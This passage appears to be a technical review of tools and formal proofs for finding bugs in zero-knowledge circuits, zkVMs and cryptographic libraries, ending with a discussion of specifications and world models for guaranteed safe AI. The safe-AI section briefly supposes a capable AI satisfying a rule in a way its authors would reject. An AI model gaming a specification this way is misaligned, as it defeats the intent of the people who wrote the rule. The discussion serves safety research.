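The documentation for Veridise's Picus lists three possible verdicts. "Safe" means that the circuit is deterministic, "unsafe" comes with two witnesses as a counterexample, and "unknown" means that Picus could establish neither. Civer, a similar tool, can also check conditions that the user writes, such as a limit on the size of an input.

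Fuzzers run a program many times on varied inputs. zkFuzz, built by Takahashi and colleagues, also varies the program, much as a dishonest prover would. Their example is a real circuit that halves a number x and drops the remainder. The circuit computes the result y, sets b = x − 2 · y, and requires b to be 0 or 1. Modulo 11, the input 7 should give y = 3 and b = 1. But y = 9 and b = 0 also pass, because 7 − 18 = −11, which is 0 modulo 11. If zkFuzz replaces the line that computes y with the constant 9, the altered program gives a wrong output that satisfies every constraint, which exposes the bug.

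Most random changes violate some constraint, so zkFuzz measures how far each altered program is from satisfying all the constraints, keeps the closest ones and recombines them. It also favours values that often cause problems, drawing about half of its values from within 100 of the prime, where numbers are about to wrap around.

Takahashi and colleagues ran zkFuzz and four other tools on 452 real circuits. zkFuzz found 85 bugs, 59 of them previously unknown. Developers have confirmed 39 of the new bugs and fixed 14.

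| Tool | Method | Bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circomspect | Static analysis | 63 | 74 |
| ZKAP | Static analysis | 43 | 41 |
| Picus | Solver | 22 or 23, depending on the solver | 0 |
| ConsCS | Solver | 14 | 0 |
| zkFuzz, with hints from static analysis | Fuzzing | 84 or 85, depending on the run | 0 |

zkFuzz found 97% of the 88 bugs that the five tools found together. Its share of all bugs may be lower, because the total leaves out any bug that every tool missed. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Picus and ConsCS, which look only for nondeterminism. But their main weakness was with large circuits. They found none of the 30 bugs in circuits with 100 or more constraints, and real applications often have many thousands.

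Takahashi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a circuit is underconstrained is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast general solution to any NP-complete problem, so a fast method that works for every circuit is unlikely.

### Seventy bugs from audits and disclosures

Kolozyan and colleagues ran six tools on their collection of 70 real Circom bugs, whereas toolmakers usually choose their own test cases. They first tested each bug in isolation, with only the faulty code and a small wrapper. They then tested the bugs in their original projects, but could test only 56 this way because the projects containing the other 14 no longer compiled. Each run was limited to ten minutes.

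In isolation, at least one tool found 32 of the 70 bugs (45.7%). In the full projects, at least one tool found 11 of the 56 (19.6%). The table gives the results by root cause.

| Root cause | Found in isolation | Found in full project |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraints on inputs | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Wrong translation of logic into constraints | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Unsafe reuse of a component | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
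| Value assigned but not constrained | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Faulty circuit design | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Errors in field arithmetic | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Misimplemented specification | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Other | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

(The paper's text says that tools found 20% of the assigned but unconstrained values in full projects. The count of 2 in 5 is more likely to be right, because it agrees with the total of 11.)

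The drop from 45.7% to 19.6% exaggerates the effect of project size, because the two percentages cover different sets of bugs. Among the 56 bugs whose code compiled both in isolation and in the full project, the number found still fell sharply, from 20 in isolation to 11 in the full project. The tools found 14 bugs only in isolation and 5 only in the full project, and missed 31 in both settings.

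Many of the failures were practical. Civer found 20 bugs in isolation, but it crashed or reported an error on 26 others and ran out of time on 14. Most of the timeouts in full projects came from solver queries. Circomspect never ran out of time, but it found only one bug.

The tool that found only one bug in 70 found 63 of 88 in the zkFuzz comparison. Kolozyan and colleagues attribute such differences to narrow test sets. The zkFuzz benchmark counted only bugs that at least one tool could find, which favours bugs with an obvious pattern. Test sets drawn from audits may underrepresent such bugs, since developers can run free tools and fix the bugs they report before an auditor sees the code.

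The study did not measure false alarms, so it can't show how much work it takes to pick out the real bugs from a tool's warnings. Kolozyan and colleagues add that when they used the tools on real projects, Circomspect and a solver-based tool called Ecne were much noisier than the rest. All 70 bugs were in Circom, so the results may not carry over to other languages.

The team used only modes that need no input from the user, so the figures in the table show what the tools find when nobody tells them what the circuit is for. Civer could have checked for some of the missing range checks if somebody had written down the required ranges. In isolation, the tools found all six values that the program assigned but no constraint fixed, and none of the six design faults. These numbers are small, but the contrast makes sense because a value that the prover can choose freely is suspicious in almost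 any circuit, while a design fault depends on what the designers wanted.

### What practitioners think the tools cover

Kolozyan and colleagues also surveyed 48 practitioners (36 developers or researchers and 12 auditors) about which kinds of fault are hard to detect by hand and which ones current tools cover adequately.

| Kind of fault | Adequately covered by tools | Hard to detect by hand |
|---|---|---|
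| Errors in arithmetic | 78% | 44% |
| Underconstrained circuits | 70% | 72% |
| Semantic mismatches | 30% | 53% |
| Fiat–Shamir errors | 25% | 44% |
| Flaws in the proof system | 15% | 60% |
| Misuse of cryptographic building blocks | 12% | 33% |
| System integration | 5% | 26% |

The 70% figure for underconstrained circuits looks too optimistic compared with the test results. Some respondents may have had better tools in mind, since 58% of the auditors use internal tools that the study could not test. They may also have been thinking of nondeterminism, which the tested tools handle best.

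Only 5% of respondents think tools adequately cover system integration, meaning how a proof system connects to the software around it. Comparatively few consider integration faults hard to spot by hand. That fits Veil Cash and Foom, where the flaw was easy to check for but nobody had looked.

The survey's respondents are not a random sample. The team contacted 200 people, mostly through personal channels, and 24% replied.

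### Testing zkVMs and compilers

A zkVM has far more constraints than a typical Circom circuit, which makes it harder to search. But it also has a public description of correct behaviour, the RISC-V standard. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* presents Beak, a fuzzer that uses this standard. One researcher spent about a week deriving 60 conditions from the standard and from the structure that proof systems share. For each condition, Beak has a recipe for writing programs that test it and for falsifying the recorded values that the condition should protect.

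One known bug in the zkVM OpenVM illustrates this. Some RISC-V instructions contain a 12-bit number, in which −1 appears as 4095. OpenVM splits this number into a lower part and an upper part, here 255 + 15 · 256. The upper part should be below 16, but no constraint enforced this. A prover could replace 15 with 31 and make the instruction use 8191 instead of 4095. Beak is programmed to test this rule with numbers such as −1, so it runs a program that contains −1 and then alters the upper part.

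Beak found 25 of 37 known bugs in six zkVMs, while an earlier fuzzer, Arguzz, found 5. A missing constraint counted as found only if the zkVM's own verifier accepted a complete forged proof, so these are not false alarms. Without the 60 conditions, Beak found the nine bugs that make the zkVM crash or compute a wrong result in an honest run, but none of the 28 missing constraints.

Beak found all 21 known bugs in Jolt, Nexus and OpenVM, but only 4 of the 16 in SP1, Pico and RISC Zero. Five of the bugs it missed require a forger to coordinate changes to several values. The shared conditions don't cover the other seven, which involve structures specific to one system, such as the circuits SP1 uses to merge proofs.

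*Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (Takahashi, Jana and Yang, 2026) returns to a criterion that needs no list of conditions. For a given program and input, the constraints should accept exactly one execution. If they accept none, honest provers can't produce a proof, and if they accept two, at least one is false. The paper's tool, Zebra, starts by allowing each unknown value its whole range. It then splits the ranges and discards any combination that cannot satisfy the constraints. Before counting what remains, it merges records that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as empty rows at the end of a table.

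Zebra found 11 new bugs in five zkVMs. Arguzz ran for six hours on each system and found none of them. One of the bugs, in Valida, let a prover obtain an accepted proof for any program without running any of its instructions.

When Zebra finds no bug, the circuit may still have one. Zebra verified only 61 of 127 instruction targets (48%) within its time limit, and in this test "verified" meant correct for particular inputs, assuming the rest of the zkVM was correct. Counting accepted executions also cannot show that the only one accepted is the right one.

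Even a violation of the criterion may not be a bug. Zebra flagged two further behaviours that the developers had chosen because rejecting some unusual jumps reduced the computation needed for proofs. Four of the 11 new bugs occur only in malformed programs. The developers don't expect a compiler to produce such programs, so they have left those bugs unfixed. Judging whether this is acceptable requires knowing which programs the system is meant to support.

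The compiler tester in *Lie to Me* relies on determinism too. It runs a program on two inputs that give different outputs, then combines the input of one run with the output of the other. A deterministic program cannot produce this combination, so a correct toolchain must reject it. Choosing the intermediate values is difficult because a crude mixture usually violates some unrelated constraint. The tester therefore starts with runs that differ at only one point and tries several ways of mixing them.

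The method found 13 bugs in the tools for four languages. Seven of the bugs could let a false statement through, and one, in Noir, earned a bounty of $70,000. Another Noir bug involved a flag that should indicate whether a point on an elliptic curve is the special "point at infinity". No constraint connected the flag to the point's coordinates, so a prover could label an ordinary point as infinite and change the program's result. Testing for the same length of time with only valid runs exposed none of the bugs that the method had found through accepted false witnesses.

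One of the seven bugs shows where the method fails. The Noir compiler sometimes removed a type conversion before it generated the program that computes the witness, so the program and the constraints had the same error. Even the honest runs were wrong, and there was no correct output to compare them with. The tester found this bug only because it also occasionally caused a crash.

### Limits of scale and limits of description

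These tools miss bugs for two reasons. Some circuits are too large to search in the time available, which explains why detection fell when the same bug was inside a full project. Solvers and search methods have improved quickly, and further improvements should help with this. Other bugs don't violate any description the tool has of what the circuit should do, so more computing time won't reveal them.

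Tools are therefore best at finding faults that you can define without knowing what the circuit is for. They can find more if they have a description of what it should do. zkFuzz uses the developer's own program as that description, and Beak uses the RISC-V standard. But each tool can find only departures from its description. A "safe" verdict from Picus rules out a second output for the same input, but the balance circuit would pass that check and still let people spend money they don't have.

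To catch that error without relying on the program, someone would have to specify that a payment must not exceed the sender's balance. Kolozyan and colleagues report that the effort of writing such specifications is one of the main reasons practitioners don't use the more advanced tools.

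## Verified systems with wrong or empty theorems

Several teams have tried to prove that a zkVM executes every instruction correctly. They use the RISC-V standard as a ready-made specification and a proof assistant such as Lean to check their reasoning. That check can miss a mistake in the theorem itself, as happened in several projects.

### What a proof about a zkVM covers

Developers call each group of constraints in a zkVM a chip. The addition chip, for example, has a table in which each row records one addition. A chip is sound if every row that satisfies its constraints describes a correct execution of its instruction, and complete if every correct execution has such a row.

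"Correct" means the result agrees with a reference description of the processor. Many projects now use the official RISC-V model, which its maintainers wrote in Sail, a language for describing processors. Software translates the model into Lean.

*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) sets out one such theorem in full. SP1 Hypercube is a version of Succinct's zkVM, and its addition table has 34 columns. The theorem applies to any row that satisfies the constraints and isn't padding. According to the theorem, if the reference processor starts in the row's starting state, it ends in the same state as SP1, with the sum in the right register and both moved on to the next instruction.

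This covers a single step. For a whole program, engineers would also have to prove that memory and registers are consistent across chips, that the proof system is sound, and that the verifier software rejects invalid proofs. They would need to verify the prover's software only for completeness, which requires an honest prover to find the witness, because soundness has to hold against any prover. Kolozyan and colleagues report that no zkVM has a proof covering all of these parts. Most projects have proved only that their constraints are sound.

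### What remains to be trusted

A proof assistant lets people trust a short list of components instead of a long argument. This list is the trusted computing base. For SP1's proofs, Gunton includes:

- Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each proof
- the Sail model and the software that translates it into Lean
- the software that extracts the constraints from SP1's Rust code
- the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof
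- the theorem statements, including the assumptions under which each theorem applies.

SP1's engineers used four axioms. Two state that a certain memory permission check always succeeds. Gunton says this is true for SP1, but Lean reached its computing limit before it could work through the loop that performs the check. Another axiom states that an optional memory-protection feature is off. With the feature on, the constraints would no longer force every instruction to come from the loaded program, so the theorems do not apply to that setting.

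Lean checks only that a proof establishes its theorem, so people have to check that the theorem says what they intended. Kolozyan and colleagues warn that a proof of a misstated theorem "passes the kernel while establishing nothing". Theorem statements are easy to overlook because they look like the result of the work.

### Sixty-two instructions, fifty-one proofs

Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube*, an announcement from October 2025, lists 62 instructions that the company and the security firm Nethermind had verified against the Sail model. Succinct disclosed important limits, including that it had proved nothing about memory consistency and had assumed that the mechanism connecting the chips was sound. It was less careful in its later publicity, where *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet* advertises "complete formal verification of all core RISC-V constraints".

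Gunton found complete, correct proofs for 51 of the 62. The table lists the other eleven.

| Instructions | Problem |
|---|---|
| SLTI | The theorem's assumptions contradict each other |
| JALR | An assumption excludes some valid jumps |
| LUI, AUIPC, LD | There is no theorem |
| LB, LBU | The proof is unfinished |
| LH, LHU, LW, LWU | The proof is unfinished and the theorem is wrong |

Nethermind was responsible for the 41 arithmetic instructions and had proved 40 of them. Succinct was responsible for the 21 jump, branch and memory instructions and had proved 11.

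The SLTI instruction compares a register with a constant and writes 1 if the register is smaller and 0 otherwise. The same chip handles several comparison instructions, so each row contains flags that indicate which one it executes. An engineer had copied part of the proof for a related instruction, SLTU, and left in its assumption that a certain flag is 0. The SLTI theorem also assumed that this flag is 1. No row can meet both conditions, so the theorem is vacuous, and the same assumptions could have been used to prove that SLTI always writes 5.

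Lean correctly accepted the proof, because any statement can be proved from contradictory assumptions. The mistake was hard to see because the leftover assumption was 50 lines above the theorem, and Lean added it to the theorem automatically.

The SLTI circuit was correct. Gunton reports that the intended theorem is easy to prove once the copying error is fixed, so there was nothing to exploit. But a later change could have introduced a bug into the circuit, and the proof would still have passed.

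The load theorems had a different fault. Load instructions copy one, two, four or eight bytes from memory into a register. If the next two bytes in memory are 44 and 1, a one-byte load gives 44 and a two-byte load gives 44 + 1 · 256 = 300. In the theorems for two-byte loads, an engineer had set the Sail model to load one byte, so the theorems required the answer to be 44. The theorems for four-byte loads had the same mistake. The official description of RISC-V was correct, but the engineers had connected it to the circuit wrongly.

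These proofs were also unfinished. All six load theorems relied on steps marked `sorry`, which Lean accepts in place of a missing proof. If the circuit correctly loads two bytes, a theorem that requires a one-byte result is false, so anyone who had tried to finish the proof would probably have discovered the mistake. The SLTI theorem's proof was complete, so it had no unfinished step that could reveal a problem.

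Alex Hicks found the empty and wrong theorems with the help of an AI agent, which listed each theorem with its assumptions and judged whether they made sense under the RISC-V standard. He started looking because ordinary tests had just revealed a bug in one of the supposedly verified instructions.

### A valid jump that SP1 rejected

That instruction was JALR, which adds a constant to a register, sets the last bit of the sum to zero, and jumps to the resulting address. If the register contains 1000 and the constant is 1, the processor should jump to 1000. Like Pico, SP1 did not set the last bit to zero. It required the unmodified sum to be a multiple of 4. Since 1001 is not a multiple of 4, the prover crashed. The verifier would have rejected a proof of this jump anyway.

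The bug affected completeness. Honest provers could not prove some valid programs, though nobody could use the bug to prove a false statement. Ordinary programs rarely trigger it, but an attacker might do so deliberately to stall a system that cannot continue without a proof.

The official RISC-V conformance tests exposed the bug by comparing SP1's results with those of a reference model. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests. One failure came from the bug, and the other from FENCE, an instruction SP1 has never implemented.

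The JALR theorem assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4 before any bit was cleared, which excluded exactly the inputs that failed. Removing the assumption would not have revealed the bug, because a soundness theorem covers only rows that satisfy the constraints, and no row with a sum of 1001 does. A comment in the proof file noted that the assumption could be derived from the constraints in a newer version of SP1. The engineers would have needed a completeness theorem to find the bug by proof, and that was outside the project's scope.

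Succinct fixed JALR in version 6.1.0. *SP1 Lean*, an entry in the Lean package index Reservoir, describes newer proofs that establish soundness for the chips with no unfinished steps. Its developers have also proved most of completeness, although five of those proofs still have gaps. They check that the constraints in Lean exactly match those the Rust code produces. They do not yet claim to have verified the whole zkVM.

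### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

Engineers outside zero-knowledge proofs have made similar mistakes. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) examined libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptography libraries from Cryspen. The messaging service Signal uses code from both. Kobeissi reports thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in code that Cryspen had not verified. For example, a counter in hpke-rs could wrap around to zero, causing the encryption to reuse numbers that must never repeat.

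The other four were in verified specifications and proofs. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), published by Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, explains three of them, all concerning ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers.

One step of ML-KEM multiplies a number by 3329, divides it by a power of two, and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programs usually round by adding half the divisor, dividing, and dropping the remainder. If the divisor is 16, they should add 8, so an input of 1 gives (3329 + 8) / 16, which rounds down to 208. Cryspen's specification instead added 1664, the right number for a neighbouring function that divides by 3329. It therefore turned an input of 1 into 312 and an input of 0 into 104.

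Elsewhere, the specification added polynomials in two different representations without converting them first, which is like adding miles to kilometres. In both cases the Rust code was right and the specification was wrong. The third error was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095, always fit in one bit. A developer had apparently copied the one-bit version and forgotten to change the number.

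The proof assistant did not reject this false lemma because it was never run to check it. Cryspen's build settings accepted the proofs in some modules without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned on full checking. The project's documentation still listed the modules as verified. As with SP1's load instructions, the wrong specifications lasted because nobody had completed a proof that depended on them.

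Before Symbolic Software published these three findings, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had replied to the earlier ones in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He argues that verification is meant to remove certain kinds of bug from the verified parts of a library, so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest, and was never meant to make the whole library free of bugs. In his experience, bugs keep appearing in unverified wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components stay free of them. He admits that specifications can be wrong. The developers of HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code, twice had to correct a specification in nine years.

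Bhargavan also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux, and that he would be very interested to hear of any. Symbolic Software replied the same day with its three findings. His statement is still literally true, because the ML-KEM code that people run was correct. But he also wrote that every change to the repository must pass verification again, which is hard to reconcile with build settings that skip some proofs.

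Symbolic Software sells audits and complains that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, so it is not a neutral party. But it gives files and line numbers for its claims, so others can check them. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post supporting Kobeissi, Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

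Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but he also found that the two projects differed greatly in how well they documented their proofs, reran them and explained what the proofs covered. In a second paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), he argues that the tool which translates Cryspen's Rust code for the proof assistant can change what the code means.

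### Proofs about the wrong property

A theorem can be true and correctly stated but cover less than readers suppose. Nethermind's *Formal Verification of the ZKSync Verifier* (2025) describes a proof about the contract that checks ZKsync's proofs. In about two and a half months, engineers proved that the contract's 1,710 lines of code behave the same way as a shorter, more abstract verifier. Nethermind calls this property honesty, meaning the contract carries out the verification algorithm exactly as specified.

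The engineers did not prove that the algorithm is sound, and they compared their abstract verifier with the published descriptions of PlonK and a related method only by eye. Nethermind acknowledges both limits and says that honesty was the project's sole goal. For soundness, it cites a pen-and-paper proof of a slightly simpler version of the verifier.

The result is still useful because it rules out programming errors that make the contract depart from the algorithm. But it doesn't protect against a faulty algorithm, such as the one the Bulletproofs paper originally recommended.

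In the most serious case, the developers did claim to have proved soundness. In *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) re-examined an implementation of a zero-knowledge protocol called LPZK. Its developers, including Pereira, had written it in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, and translated it into a working program, which they presented as having machine-checked guarantees of completeness, soundness and secrecy.

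Oechsner and colleagues found that the soundness proof was wrong and that honest verifiers could accept false statements. The formal definition of secrecy was inadequate, and for one class of protocols it allowed the verifier to recover the witness. They also found a gap in the earlier pen-and-paper secrecy proof that the formal one was based on. In this case the program itself had critical vulnerabilities, whereas the errors in SP1's theorems and Cryspen's ML-KEM specification had left correct code with a weaker guarantee than advertised.

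### A proof that could not be finished

Engineers can also learn a lot from a proof that fails. Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025) describes an attempt to verify a circuit from Scroll that computes Keccak-256, a hash function used throughout Ethereum. The engineers wrote a mathematical description of the function in Lean and tried to prove that the circuit's constraints implied this description. They completed most of the proof.

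They could not prove the part about a column that marks the end of the input. The circuit was supposed to set this marker only at the end, but its constraints did not enforce that. A dishonest prover could therefore claim any hash value for a large class of inputs. The engineers confirmed this by constructing a false witness that satisfied every constraint.

Scroll had already replaced the circuit with one without the bug. It also considered the old circuit safe because only Scroll's own prover could submit proofs, so trusting that prover was enough. Nethermind objects that, by the same argument, the system would not need constraints at all.

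Verification has had other successes. SP1's 51 sound instructions include division and remainder, which many circuits have got wrong. Axiom's *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* reports Lean proofs that two hash circuits in another zkVM are correct for every input. Veridise found three critical bugs in ZKsync's Airbender in a 2026 review that combined proofs of determinism with fuzzing and manual review.

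### Testing the theorem

Contradictory assumptions are the easiest of these faults to look for. *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of the manual for Certora's verification tool, gives the example of a rule that requires x to be greater than 2 and less than 1, which passes whatever the program does. The tool therefore checks separately whether any value meets the requirements, and warns the user if none does.

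A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) describes a simple version of this check, in which the user replaces a conjecture's conclusion with 1 = 0 and runs an automatic prover before trying to prove the conjecture itself. If the prover succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. Either check should have caught the flag in the SLTI theorem. A failed attempt to prove 1 = 0 is weaker evidence because the prover may have missed a contradiction. Exhibiting one row that meets all the assumptions would show that they are consistent.

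Some contradictions arise only for particular inputs. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb, 2025) gives the example of a search function whose specification promises something impossible if a program looks for 47 in a list that contains only 42 and 43. From that promise, one can derive the false claim that the function has found 45. Tomb suggests measuring how much of a program a proof covers. If no change to a line could make the verification fail, the proof does not depend on that line, and someone should find out why.

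These checks do not detect a theorem whose assumptions are consistent but whose conclusion is wrong. People can detect such a theorem by running the specification on examples with known answers. The bytes 44 and 1 would have exposed the error in SP1's two-byte loads, and the input 0 would have exposed Cryspen's rounding error. Property-based testing automates this by generating many inputs and checking whether the results have the expected properties.

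Tests can also show whether a model matches the deployed code. Kolozyan and colleagues describe a hand-written model of the zkVM Jolt. The developers compared the model's lookup tables with the Rust code, trying every input for tables with up to 65,536 entries and random inputs for larger ones. In keynote slides, Kim (2026) recommends combining testing with proof by trying to prove properties that pass the tests and still testing proven properties on the real system.

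Gunton recommends building towards a few theorems about the whole system, because readers can't easily work out what dozens of small ones prove together. An overall theorem would also have exposed most of SP1's gaps. To use the SLTI theorem in a larger proof, an engineer would have to show that a row meets its assumptions, which is impossible. A missing theorem for LUI would leave an unfinished step in the larger proof, and Lean can list every such step on which a theorem depends. The newer SP1 proofs include a theorem about the whole machine.

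Gunton also wants projects to state exactly which versions they verified. Succinct specified its version of Lean but not the version of SP1 it extracted the constraints from, so nobody could tell which code the theorems described. He recommends re-extracting the constraints and rechecking the proofs after every relevant change. zkVMs change quickly, and Kolozyan and colleagues found that several published proofs concern code that is now obsolete.

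People still have to read the theorems. Kolozyan and colleagues want specifications to be independently reviewed by both the people who decide what a protocol is for and those who assess its security. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* illustrates the work involved. At Succinct, Dalal used AI to formalise a 30-page cryptography paper in Lean. The proofs needed little human attention and exposed an error in the paper, which had claimed perfect secrecy for a protocol that was only statistically secret.

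Most of the human effort went into checking the definitions and theorem statements, which can run to a thousand lines for a full protocol. Some of the mistakes were easy to miss. In one definition, a dishonest prover did not keep information that a real attacker would have kept, so a soundness theorem based on that definition would have been true but too weak. Dalal's team found most of these mistakes only after building a page that showed each formal statement next to its English version.

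## What guaranteed safe AI asks of a specification

The engineers who verified SP1 could look up each instruction's correct behavior in the RISC-V standard. No such standard exists for an AI system that drives a car or advises patients. Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless want developers of safety-critical AI to supply similar evidence, in the form of a quantitative guarantee whose assumptions outsiders can inspect. They describe the parts of such a guarantee and admit that each is hard to produce.

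### The guarantee as a formula

In its simplest form, the guarantee is an inequality:

> Under W, Pr(the system's behaviour satisfies S) ≥ 1 − ε

S is the safety specification, for example "the car never hits a pedestrian". W is the world model, which gives the probability of each possible outcome of each action the system might take. Pr is a probability calculated within that model, and ε is the largest acceptable chance of failure. If ε is 0.001, the system may violate S in at most one run in a thousand on average. If ε is 0, it never violates S in the model. The safety verifier has to establish the inequality for a particular AI system.

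The paper's formal definition is more general. It treats the AI system as a policy, a rule that chooses actions based on everything the system has observed and done so far. The specification gives each combination of policy and world model a score from 0 to 1, such as the probability of satisfying S, and the verifier computes or estimates that score.

A world model may also contain a range of probabilities when the exact value is unknown. Suppose people step in front of a warehouse robot on between 1 and 3 of every 1,000 trips, and the robot fails to stop one time in ten. The chance of a collision on a trip is then between 0.0001 and 0.0003. The verifier has to use the worst case, so it can't justify an ε below 0.0003.

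The guarantee is relative to both the world model W and the specification S. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. But the specification determines which effects are relevant. If it omits a kind of harm, the engineers building the world model have no formal reason to include that harm.

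A circuit's specification usually needs no world model because it relates inputs to outputs. For example, the zero test must return 1 for the input 0, whatever happens elsewhere. Harm depends on what a system's outputs lead to, so a verifier can rule it out only with a model of those consequences.

That model may be wrong, and the paper shows how to allow for this in a simple case. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most δ in each of n steps. If the verifier has proved that the system always satisfies S in the model, then the system satisfies S in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)^n. For δ = 0.001 and steps of one hour, this lower bound is 97.6% for a day but only 0.016% for a year. The system could do far better than that over a year, but the proof no longer gives much reason to expect it.

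This calculation has no term for the chance that S is wrong. To address this, the paper proposes verifying against several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. This helps if at least one specification contains the missing requirement.

### A drug pump that keeps to its limit

In an invented example, engineers prove that an AI-controlled drug pump never delivers more than 5 mg in any hour. The doctors also want no patient to receive more than 60 mg a day, but nobody has written this down. A pump that runs at its hourly limit delivers 120 mg in 24 hours, twice the intended maximum. The proof is still valid because the pump never delivered more than 5 mg in an hour.

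In the formula, S is the hourly limit, and W describes the motor, the clock and the concentration of the drug. Even a guarantee with ε = 0 covers only the hourly limit. Someone has to add the requirement that the total over any 24 hours is at most 60 mg. The same pump then fails verification, because it can exceed 60 mg in the thirteenth hour. As with StealthDrop, the original specification did not fully express what was intended.

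Even the hourly limit is easy to get wrong. If the formal version counted clock hours, the pump could deliver 5 mg just before two o'clock and another 5 mg just after. The proof can also rely on a false assumption about the world. If W assumes 1 mg of drug per millilitre and a nurse loads a bag with twice that concentration, the patient gets up to 10 mg an hour.

A better world model could have exposed the missing daily limit. Suppose W also describes the patient's body, and S requires the amount of drug in it to stay below 40 mg. If the body removes a tenth of the drug each hour, a pump delivering 5 mg an hour raises the amount towards 50 mg, where removal balances delivery. The pump therefore fails verification, even though nobody thought of a daily limit.

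But the engineers now have to know what amount is toxic and how fast each patient removes the drug. For a patient who removes a twentieth each hour, the amount rises towards 100 mg. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that we have to learn from data.

### How the paper grades each component

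The paper ranks approaches to each component by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded, not by how likely they are to succeed. The table gives the levels for specifications.

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
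| 4 | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts |
| 5 | Rules that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have audited |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete formal account of everything people might want, in every context |

The pump's hourly limit is at level 3, and so are most of the circuit specifications that engineers have verified.

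World models are graded from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no world model, and the assumptions are hidden in the training data. At level 1 the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3 human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4 somebody has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. An example is a proof that a program sorts any list correctly.

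The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests are near the bottom, and fuzzers are at levels 4 and 5. At level 6, the verifier would cover every input if it ran forever, and at level 8 it can also report how much it has left to cover. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof that failure is impossible in the model counts as one. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for a person to follow.

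Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. For formal proofs they think level 9 suffices, because people can trust a checking program of a few hundred lines without reading the proof. The scale measures only how firmly the verifier has established its result, so the Lean proof of the empty SLTI theorem would rank as high as a proof of the theorem the engineers intended.

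### Where specifications could come from

Control engineers routinely write safety specifications and prove that systems meet them, for example that a robot will avoid collisions or that a drone will stay within a safe region. Specifications get harder to write as the system's work becomes more open-ended. Requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice would involve modeling what people do with the advice. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

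The paper's appendix offers a starting definition of harm. Each outcome gets a value between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default value that represents what people would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and a different action would have led to a better one. For example, if the default is 0.7, a dose of a drug that leads to an outcome of 0.4 is harmful if withholding it would have led to 0.8. With a default of 0.3, the same dose would cause no harm. Whether an action counts as harmful therefore depends partly on who sets the default, and the paper concedes that applying the definition in a complex world model would be challenging.

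Developers could also try to learn a specification by inferring what people value from their choices. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge serious problems with this approach. Different sets of values can explain the same choices, so even unlimited data may not identify the right one. The result also depends heavily on what the method assumes about human behaviour, and it is usually a neural network that nobody can interpret.

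Another approach treats the interaction as a game in which the AI and a person share a goal that only the person knows. The AI then has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Verifying this behaviour requires a model of how people's actions reflect their preferences, so this approach has many of the same problems.

Some specifications avoid concepts that are hard to define. They can require a stricter property that is sufficient for safety, such as the AI having no incentive to influence the outside world, or they can apply to the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can define formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image, but "the car does not hit anyone" is easier to state.

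A substitute for safety is riskier when it only tends to accompany safety. The paper cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A capable AI system that searches for the best way to satisfy a rule may find one that the people who wrote the rule would have rejected. To reduce this risk, the paper requires specifications that a system can satisfy completely. For example, a system can completely satisfy "keep the risk of injury below one in a million", but it can always do more to "make people as healthy as possible".

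Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. That is a fair point about training, since a reward function can be wrong too. But users may rely more on a method that offers stronger assurance, so an omitted requirement can do more harm.

### Modelling people and the rest of the world

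World models also have problems, especially where people are involved, because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself amount to a general AI. The paper therefore suggests describing what people might do without predicting what they will do. For a warehouse, the model could allow a worker to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and the verifier would have to show that the robot is safe in every case. Such a model is easy to understand, but the robot may have to move very slowly to pass verification.

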